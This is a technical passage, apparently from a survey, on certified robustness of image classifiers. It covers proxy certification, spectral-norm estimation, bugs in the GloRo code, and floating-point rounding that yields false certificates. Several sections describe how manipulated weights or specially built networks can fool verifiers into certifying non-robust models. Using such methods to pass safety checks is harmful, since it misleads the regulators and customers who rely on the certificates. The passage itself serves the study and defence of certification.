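At radius 0.14, the certification step takes one network evaluation instead of 1,950. Including the 50 votes for the label, the total falls from 2,000 to 51. The proxy approves 77% of the images that smoothing certifies, and about 4% of its approvals are for images that smoothing doesn't certify. Some of those images are probably robust, because smoothing fails to certify some robust images.

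It is fairer to compare the 2.29% with 2.7% than with the full 5% limit, because the images were clean and the rest of the allowance is reserved for attacks.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the average rate of false approvals stayed below 2% at every radius. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from only two calibration runs, and an attack designed to raise the proxy's score as well might cause more false approvals.

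At radius 0.75, the limit on clean images is about 0.08%. Because of the extra 1 in the calibration formula, even a threshold with no wrong approvals needs about 1,200 held-out images to meet this limit, so with 500 the proxy approves nothing. A variant called ProxC-H avoids this problem by drawing up to 20,000 noisy copies of each held-out image and bounding the effect of an attack on each copy separately. It chooses a threshold with one set of noise and checks it with another, much as CERTIFY does when choosing and checking a class. For a vision transformer, this raised the approved share from 37.5% to 49.8% at radius 0.5, and from 0% to 38.9% at radius 0.75.

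The 5% limit applies to all inputs, so it is a weak check on approvals when there are few of them. In a test on news articles, the attacker could insert up to five tokens (words or parts of words). The proxy approved 4.5% of articles, with a measured risk of 3.3%. If risk is defined here as it was for images, the full certificate did not support nearly three quarters of these approvals. Many of those articles may still have been safe against insertions, because the full certificate also covers deletions and substitutions.

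The result also depends on which images are in the held-out set. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0, Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 sets of 500 images. The rate of unsupported approvals averaged 5.00% with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so about half of the sets gave a threshold whose rate exceeded the 5% limit. This matters because a user normally calibrates once and keeps the result. Using 5,000 images halves the standard deviation. The calculation also assumes that the full certificates on the held-out images are correct, and allowing for their chance of error raises the limit from 5% to at most 5.1%.

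### Falling back on the full certificate

ProxC can also serve as a first stage, with the program running the full certificate only on images that ProxC rejects. At radius 0.14, this approves 72.35% of images, made up of the 70.06% that smoothing certifies and the 2.29% that only ProxC approves. The second stage recovers every image that ProxC wrongly rejected, but ProxC's mistaken approvals remain because the program doesn't recheck them.

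This mode saves much less computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues report an average of 829 evaluations per image instead of 2,000. They assume that the proxy rejects 39.9% of images, but an approval rate of 56.11% means that it rejects 43.9%, which gives about 907 evaluations, a 2.2-fold reduction. The early-stopping methods from the previous section can also save this much on some networks while keeping a guarantee for each image. The two approaches can be combined, since early stopping makes the fallback faster.

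A user who can't accept the false approvals could instead run the full certificate only on images the proxy approves. At radius 0.14, this would take about 1,145 evaluations per image and certify 53.8% of images, each with the usual high-probability guarantee. The proxy's errors would leave some certifiable images uncertified but couldn't create false certificates.

### Who bears the errors

A limit on the average error allows errors to concentrate in particular classes, and in practice they do. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at radius 0.12, where the limit on clean images is 2.97%.

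| Class | Unsupported approvals, share of the class | Approved | Unsupported share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3.46% | 62.1% | 5.6% |
| Deer | 3.16% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Cat | 2.75% | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| Ship | 2.51% | 66.0% | 3.8% |
| All classes | 2.80% | 47.0% | 5.95% |

Four of the ten classes exceed the limit. An approved cat or deer is about three times as likely as an approved ship to lack support, meaning that smoothing's full certificate would not have been available for it. Cats and deer also receive far fewer approvals. In a medical or identity-checking system, the equivalent would be a group of patients or customers who get fewer and less reliable approvals while the overall figure stays within its limit.

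Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest calibrating each class separately, which needs more data. At this radius, each class needs at least 33 held-out images before the proxy can approve anything, or 33,000 in total for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Separate thresholds also create a new problem under attack, because the program would have to choose the threshold from the predicted class, which the attacker is trying to change.

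The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the original images. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that an attacker may change each image within the ball, but the clean images must follow the deployment distribution. Among 1,000 ordinary photographs, an attacker could expect the proxy to approve about 23 that the full certificate doesn't support. The attacker could then make nearly every approval false by testing the photographs on a copy of the system and submitting only those that an attack can exploit.

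Attackers can also benefit from resubmitting an image, because ProxC draws fresh noise each time. An image with a 10% chance of approval on each attempt has a 90% chance of being approved at least once in 22 attempts. With ordinary smoothing, a vulnerable image's chance of approval on each attempt is at most the stated failure probability, typically 0.1%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues say the proxy is suitable for dataset audits, robustness monitoring, high-volume content pipelines, and services that use it to decide whether to run the full certificate. Audits and monitoring fit the guarantee well because their results are averages and the user chooses the sample. Content pipelines seem a poor fit when they screen uploads for prohibited material, because people trying to evade the screen choose what to upload and can try again after a rejection.

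## Certificates undermined by power iteration and rounding

RRISE and ProxC give up the guarantee for each input in exchange for speed. A certifier can also lose that guarantee by accident, when its proof is correct but the program computes something slightly different. The program may stop an iterative calculation before it converges, or round numbers that the proof treats as exact.

### The largest singular value, from below and from above

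The simplest certificate divides the margin by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant. Lipschitz-bounded networks are designed or trained to keep this constant small. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. A ReLU has constant 1, and a weight matrix's constant is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Programs approximate this value iteratively.

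Power iteration estimates the largest singular value of a matrix M. It starts with a vector, usually a random one, and repeatedly multiplies it by M and then by the transpose Mᵀ. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current vector. M can't stretch any vector by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate approaches that value from below.

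Gram iteration replaces the matrix M with MᵀM in each round, which squares every singular value. After k rounds, it computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and takes the square root k times to restore the original scale. The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. The largest singular value dominates this sum more with each round, so the estimate approaches the original matrix's largest singular value from above.

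The matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a largest singular value of 2. If power iteration starts from (1, 1)/√2, the matrix turns this vector into (2, 1)/√2, which has length √2.5 = 1.581. The next vector points along (4, 1), and the matrix stretches it by √(65/17) = 1.955. Gram iteration starts with the Frobenius norm of the original matrix, which is √5 = 2.236. The next matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and a Frobenius norm of √17, whose square root is 2.031.

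| Estimate | Power iteration | Certified radius too large by | Gram iteration | Certified radius too small by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.581 | 26% | 2.236 | 11% |
| Second | 1.955 | 2.3% | 2.031 | 1.5% |
| Third | 1.997 | 0.15% | 2.001 | 0.05% |

Power iteration can do much worse on a large matrix. For a diagonal matrix with one 2 and 3,071 ones on the diagonal, the spectral norm is 2. Starting from a vector with equal entries, power iteration gives 1.0005, 1.008, 1.11 and 1.65 as its first four estimates, so stopping after the fourth makes the certified radius 21% too large. Gram iteration gives 55.5, 7.5, 2.8 and 2.006. If the starting vector is at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch, power iteration in exact arithmetic never converges to that direction.

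Training can tolerate such errors, and power iteration is fast enough to run at every training step. Each round needs only two matrix-vector products, whereas a round of Gram iteration multiplies two matrices, which would take too long. In certification, the errors of the layers compound. If the estimate for each of eight layers is 1% too low, the certified radius is 8% too large.

Brau and colleagues describe networks that divide a layer's weights by a power-iteration estimate so that the layer's constant should be 1. With the second estimate in the table, the constant would be 2/1.955 = 1.023. They also describe Björck orthogonalisation, which repeatedly changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. When the values approach 1 from below like this, stopping early is safe because the network uses the matrix that the iteration produced, and that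 matrix has a constant below 1.

### Flaws in the GloRo code

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced globally robust networks (GloRo) in 2021. GloRo uses power iteration to estimate a network's Lipschitz constants during training, and its reference code uses the same estimates to certify predictions afterwards. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three further flaws in that code.

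One flaw is in the power iteration. After each round, the program divides the vector by its length to keep the numbers in range, and it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are very small, the vector's length can be below 10⁻⁹, and the division no longer restores it to 1. The vector then shrinks from round to round, and the estimate comes out too low. The error is about 6% for a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, but it can be far larger.

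Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with no robust training and rescaled its weights in a way that barely changed its true Lipschitz constants. The GloRo code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. However, the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified. The network's true certified accuracy was therefore at most about 13%. Someone could publish such a model online as both accurate and robust, and a check with the GloRo code would seem to confirm the claim.

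The code also mishandles ties. When all classes have the same score, the input lies on a decision boundary and its robust radius is zero, but the code certifies it at any radius. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs for digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The remaining flaw is that rounding makes the computed Lipschitz constant 0 when weights are near 10⁻³⁸, so the code certifies every prediction at every radius.

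### A certifier with machine-checked code

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. Under the specification, if the program certifies a prediction at radius ε, a network that computes exactly gives the same class to every input within ε of the original input.

The certifier uses Gram iteration with exact fractions. These would soon become too long to handle, so in each round it cuts them to 16 decimal places and adds an upper bound on what it removed. It computes square roots by repeatedly replacing a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. Starting from 5, the results for √5 are 3, 2.333, 2.238 and so on, never below the true value. For the network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, the certifier's bound is still valid, but it is more than 10²⁶ times too large and therefore useless in practice.

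For networks trained normally with GloRo, the safe bounds hardly changed the results. On MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images and the GloRo code 95.76%. The difference was 0.05 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. These small gaps suggest that training did not favour weights for which power iteration converges slowly, although an optimiser could in principle do so. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. Certifying each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds.

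This supports using power iteration in training and a valid bound in certification, as Tobler and colleagues recommend. Their program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes that the network itself computes in exact arithmetic, which deployed networks don't do.

### Randomized smoothing with rounded noise

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format has 24, the 64-bit format 53, and the 16-bit format 11. The computer rounds any result that needs more digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

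Rounding can invalidate the radius that randomized smoothing computes from the votes, because the smoothing theorem requires exact Gaussian noise and a computer adds rounded noise. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) presents a classifier that takes a single number as input and exploits this difference. When a computer adds noise to a number and rounds the sum, the last digits can reveal the original number. The classifier looks for signs of one value, 210/255. With σ = 0.5, it assigned class 1 to essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of that value, but to only 46% of the noisy copies of 0.

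The standard calculation certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier predicts the other class at 0, about 0.8 away. The calculation used a simple confidence limit, and the Clopper–Pearson limit gives an even larger radius of 1.9. The failure probability of 0.001 doesn't account for this error, because it covers only the error in estimating the vote share, which was accurate. Drawing more noise samples would make the false radius larger.

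The effect is stronger with images. The theorem relies on an overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to a pixel value in one image sometimes gives a number that noise could never produce from the other. Voráček and Hein found that for most brightness levels there is another level, at most 2/255 away, for which this happens at least 1% of the time. Across 1,536 values, half of those in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy could have come from either image falls to 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. Of 100,000 votes, probably none will be based on a noisy copy that both images could have produced.

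Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Standard smoothing certified all of the first 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, but each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to behave like this by chance. Voráček and Hein worried that a company could add such behaviour to a normal network so that it appears only on a known test set. They compared this with carmakers whose cars recognised an emissions test.

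Their repair rounds each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level before the network sees it. Only a few thousand outcomes are then possible for each pixel, so the program can compute their probabilities to high precision in advance. To draw a noisy pixel, it compares a random 64-bit integer with a list of thresholds and never adds floating-point noise to the image. The theorem then applies to the rounding and network combined. It still holds when the network rounds internally, because it allows any base classifier whose output doesn't depend on earlier inputs.

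On the ordinary networks Voráček and Hein tested, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The time to certify a CIFAR-10 image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the program reused one set of noise for all images, and to 31.7 seconds when it drew fresh noise for each image. For ImageNet, with 10,000 votes, fresh noise raised the time from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Reusing noise is acceptable for a fixed test set, although false certificates on different images are then no longer independent, and the earlier correction for a whole test set assumes that they are. A public service still needs fresh noise, for the reason given earlier. Voráček and Hein attribute the extra time to their implementation, so a faster sampler may remove most of it.

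### Lipschitz certificates for networks that round

Voráček and Hein expected rounding errors in Lipschitz-bounded networks to be very small. Lipschitz certificates are also conservative, because they use the largest rate of change anywhere, so their safety margin might be enough to cover these errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding could still lead to false certificates, using the Dafny certifier and the three networks from the earlier study. The certifier's own calculations have no rounding errors, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

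Murray searched for false certificates at any radius by starting from test images and moving to the decision boundary. This produced 30 false certificates for each network, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. Murray also attacked the certified test images at their standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10) and found no false certificates.

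Murray then changed the weights so that the networks would compute almost the same function in exact arithmetic but make rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two lost less than two percentage points. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, so the certifier could not detect the change. Attacks at the standard radii now showed that certificates were false for 24 MNIST images (0.25% of those certified), 204 Fashion-MNIST images (2.5%) and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher.

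Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so the rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray's repaired certifier keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts the rounding error separately. It certifies a prediction if, for every competing class,

computed margin − L × ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0,

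where L is the largest rate at which that margin can change in exact arithmetic. E₀ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₁ limits it at every other input in the ball. The argument goes from the computed margin at the original input to the exact one, from there to the exact margin at the changed input, and finally to the computed margin there. The first and last steps each allow for rounding.

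The program computes E₀ and E₁ layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by slightly more than its largest singular value, and it also adds new rounding error. The new error grows with the size of the numbers and with how many of them the layer adds. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which adds 3,072 products, the relative error is at most about 3,072 × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.0002. In 16-bit arithmetic the same calculation gives 1.5, which makes the bound useless, so the certifier rejects the network. The program also checks that no input in the ball can produce a number too large for the format.

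Before deployment, a user can tighten these limits by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the two results differ. Murray also moved the matrix products of Gram iteration from exact fractions to 64-bit arithmetic, with an upper bound on the rounding error. This cut the preparation time for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

The repaired certifier rejected every known false certificate and certified nothing on the manipulated networks at the standard radii. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that implements it has not been formally verified. Murray compared the program's exact-arithmetic core with the verified certifier, and the outputs matched.

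### Lost certificates and the comparison with ERAN

Allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of the six main networks. On the sixth, trained on CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, and the 64-bit measurements raised it to 33.0%. A network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, lost only 1.2 points, so network size doesn't explain the drop. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the safety margin grows with the certified radius. The input is about 207 times as long as the radius for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the characters.

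The table gives certified accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic, alongside Murray's figures for ERAN, an existing verifier that also accounts for rounding. EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, or 47 in the balanced version, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Data | Murray, exact arithmetic assumed | Murray, rounding included | Murray, with 64-bit measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic assumed | ERAN, rounding included |
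|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | – | – |

ERAN loses more because its analysis adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances build up through the layers. The comparison favours ERAN because it had to certify only an ℓ∞ ball that fits inside Murray's ℓ2 ball, and because the version in the table allows for slightly less rounding than a sound analysis should. ERAN's own 32-bit setting certified 90.46% on MNIST and almost nothing on the other image networks. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the version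 of ERAN in the table took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

The choice of networks favours Murray's method, however, because all of them were trained with GloRo to have small Lipschitz constants. As with the two bounds that Raghunathan and colleagues compared, a network trained for one method can score poorly under another. The rounding losses are still informative because they compare each method with itself on the same network. Neither method lost anything with 64-bit arithmetic, so a user who can accept slower predictions can avoid most of the loss by using it.

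### Complete verifiers

Complete verifiers are designed to find the exact worst case, so they have no slack to absorb rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the solver-based verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They adjusted the brightness of test images until the verifier could only just certify them, then searched for tiny changes that would make rounding errors change the prediction. They tried 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the same network and found an adversarial example within the certified ball in 82 of the 320 cases.

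With Winograd convolution, a fast but less accurate method, 32 of the 64 cases gave a false certificate. With the other implementations, 8 to 18 of the 64 did. A certificate can therefore be false for one software library even if attacks on another library fail.

The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the adjusted ones, so its loose bounds kept it from issuing false certificates. Jia and Rinard could make CROWN issue a false certificate only when they also chose the network's architecture and weights, much as Murray found with Lipschitz certificates.

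For an ordinary network, one could verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. This would probably remove many false certificates, but Jia and Rinard warn that no fixed reduction is guaranteed to be enough, because the weights determine how large the rounding errors can be. They suggest networks that use only whole-number arithmetic, or verifiers that model the rounding of a specific implementation.

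In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden trigger and exploited numerical errors in a complete verifier's solver to make the verifier declare the network robust. Verifiers that only propagate bounds and round them outwards are immune to this attack. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that defeat those verifiers too, because the networks behave differently depending on the computer's numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers.

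One of Szász and colleagues' digit classifiers had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The accuracy of another, on the same graphics card and software, changed from 0.11% to 98.11% when the program processed ten images at a time instead of one. In two of their four tests, all ten verifier configurations missed the hidden behaviour. One of these two tests used the difference in precision, which is easy to reproduce. In the other, none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered the behaviour, so an error there is possible but was not observed.

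A verifier that correctly bounds the exact function can still issue a certificate that is false for the deployed program. Bound propagation is reliable for that program if both use the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations. On a graphics card, the order can vary from run to run, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable.

### When the errors are negligible

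The case for ignoring rounding is strong for people who train their own networks and run them in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray's attacks found no false certificates at the standard radii on such networks, and Voráček and Hein saw almost no change in certified accuracy after their repair. Even Jia and Rinard's experiments required images tuned until the verifier could only just certify them. Errors at a radius of one millionth hardly matter compared with the half-point differences between training runs, or with tuning on test images. The argument is weaker in 16-bit arithmetic, where Murray's false certificates reached radii only 15 to 35 times smaller than the standard ones.

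The approximation is not acceptable when someone else supplies the network, because every severe case involved deliberately chosen weights or a specially built classifier. Natural rounding errors are small and unrelated to the certificate, but a supplier who benefits from a high score can make them large in places the certifier doesn't check. Normal accuracy doesn't rule this out, nor does an accurate vote count or a proof about the exact network. A regulator or customer should therefore recompute upper bounds on the network's Lipschitz constants and use a certifier that accounts for rounding on the system that will run it. Including the rounding terms removed 24 of 9,574 certificates for Murray's MNIST network and all 9,549 for the manipulated version.
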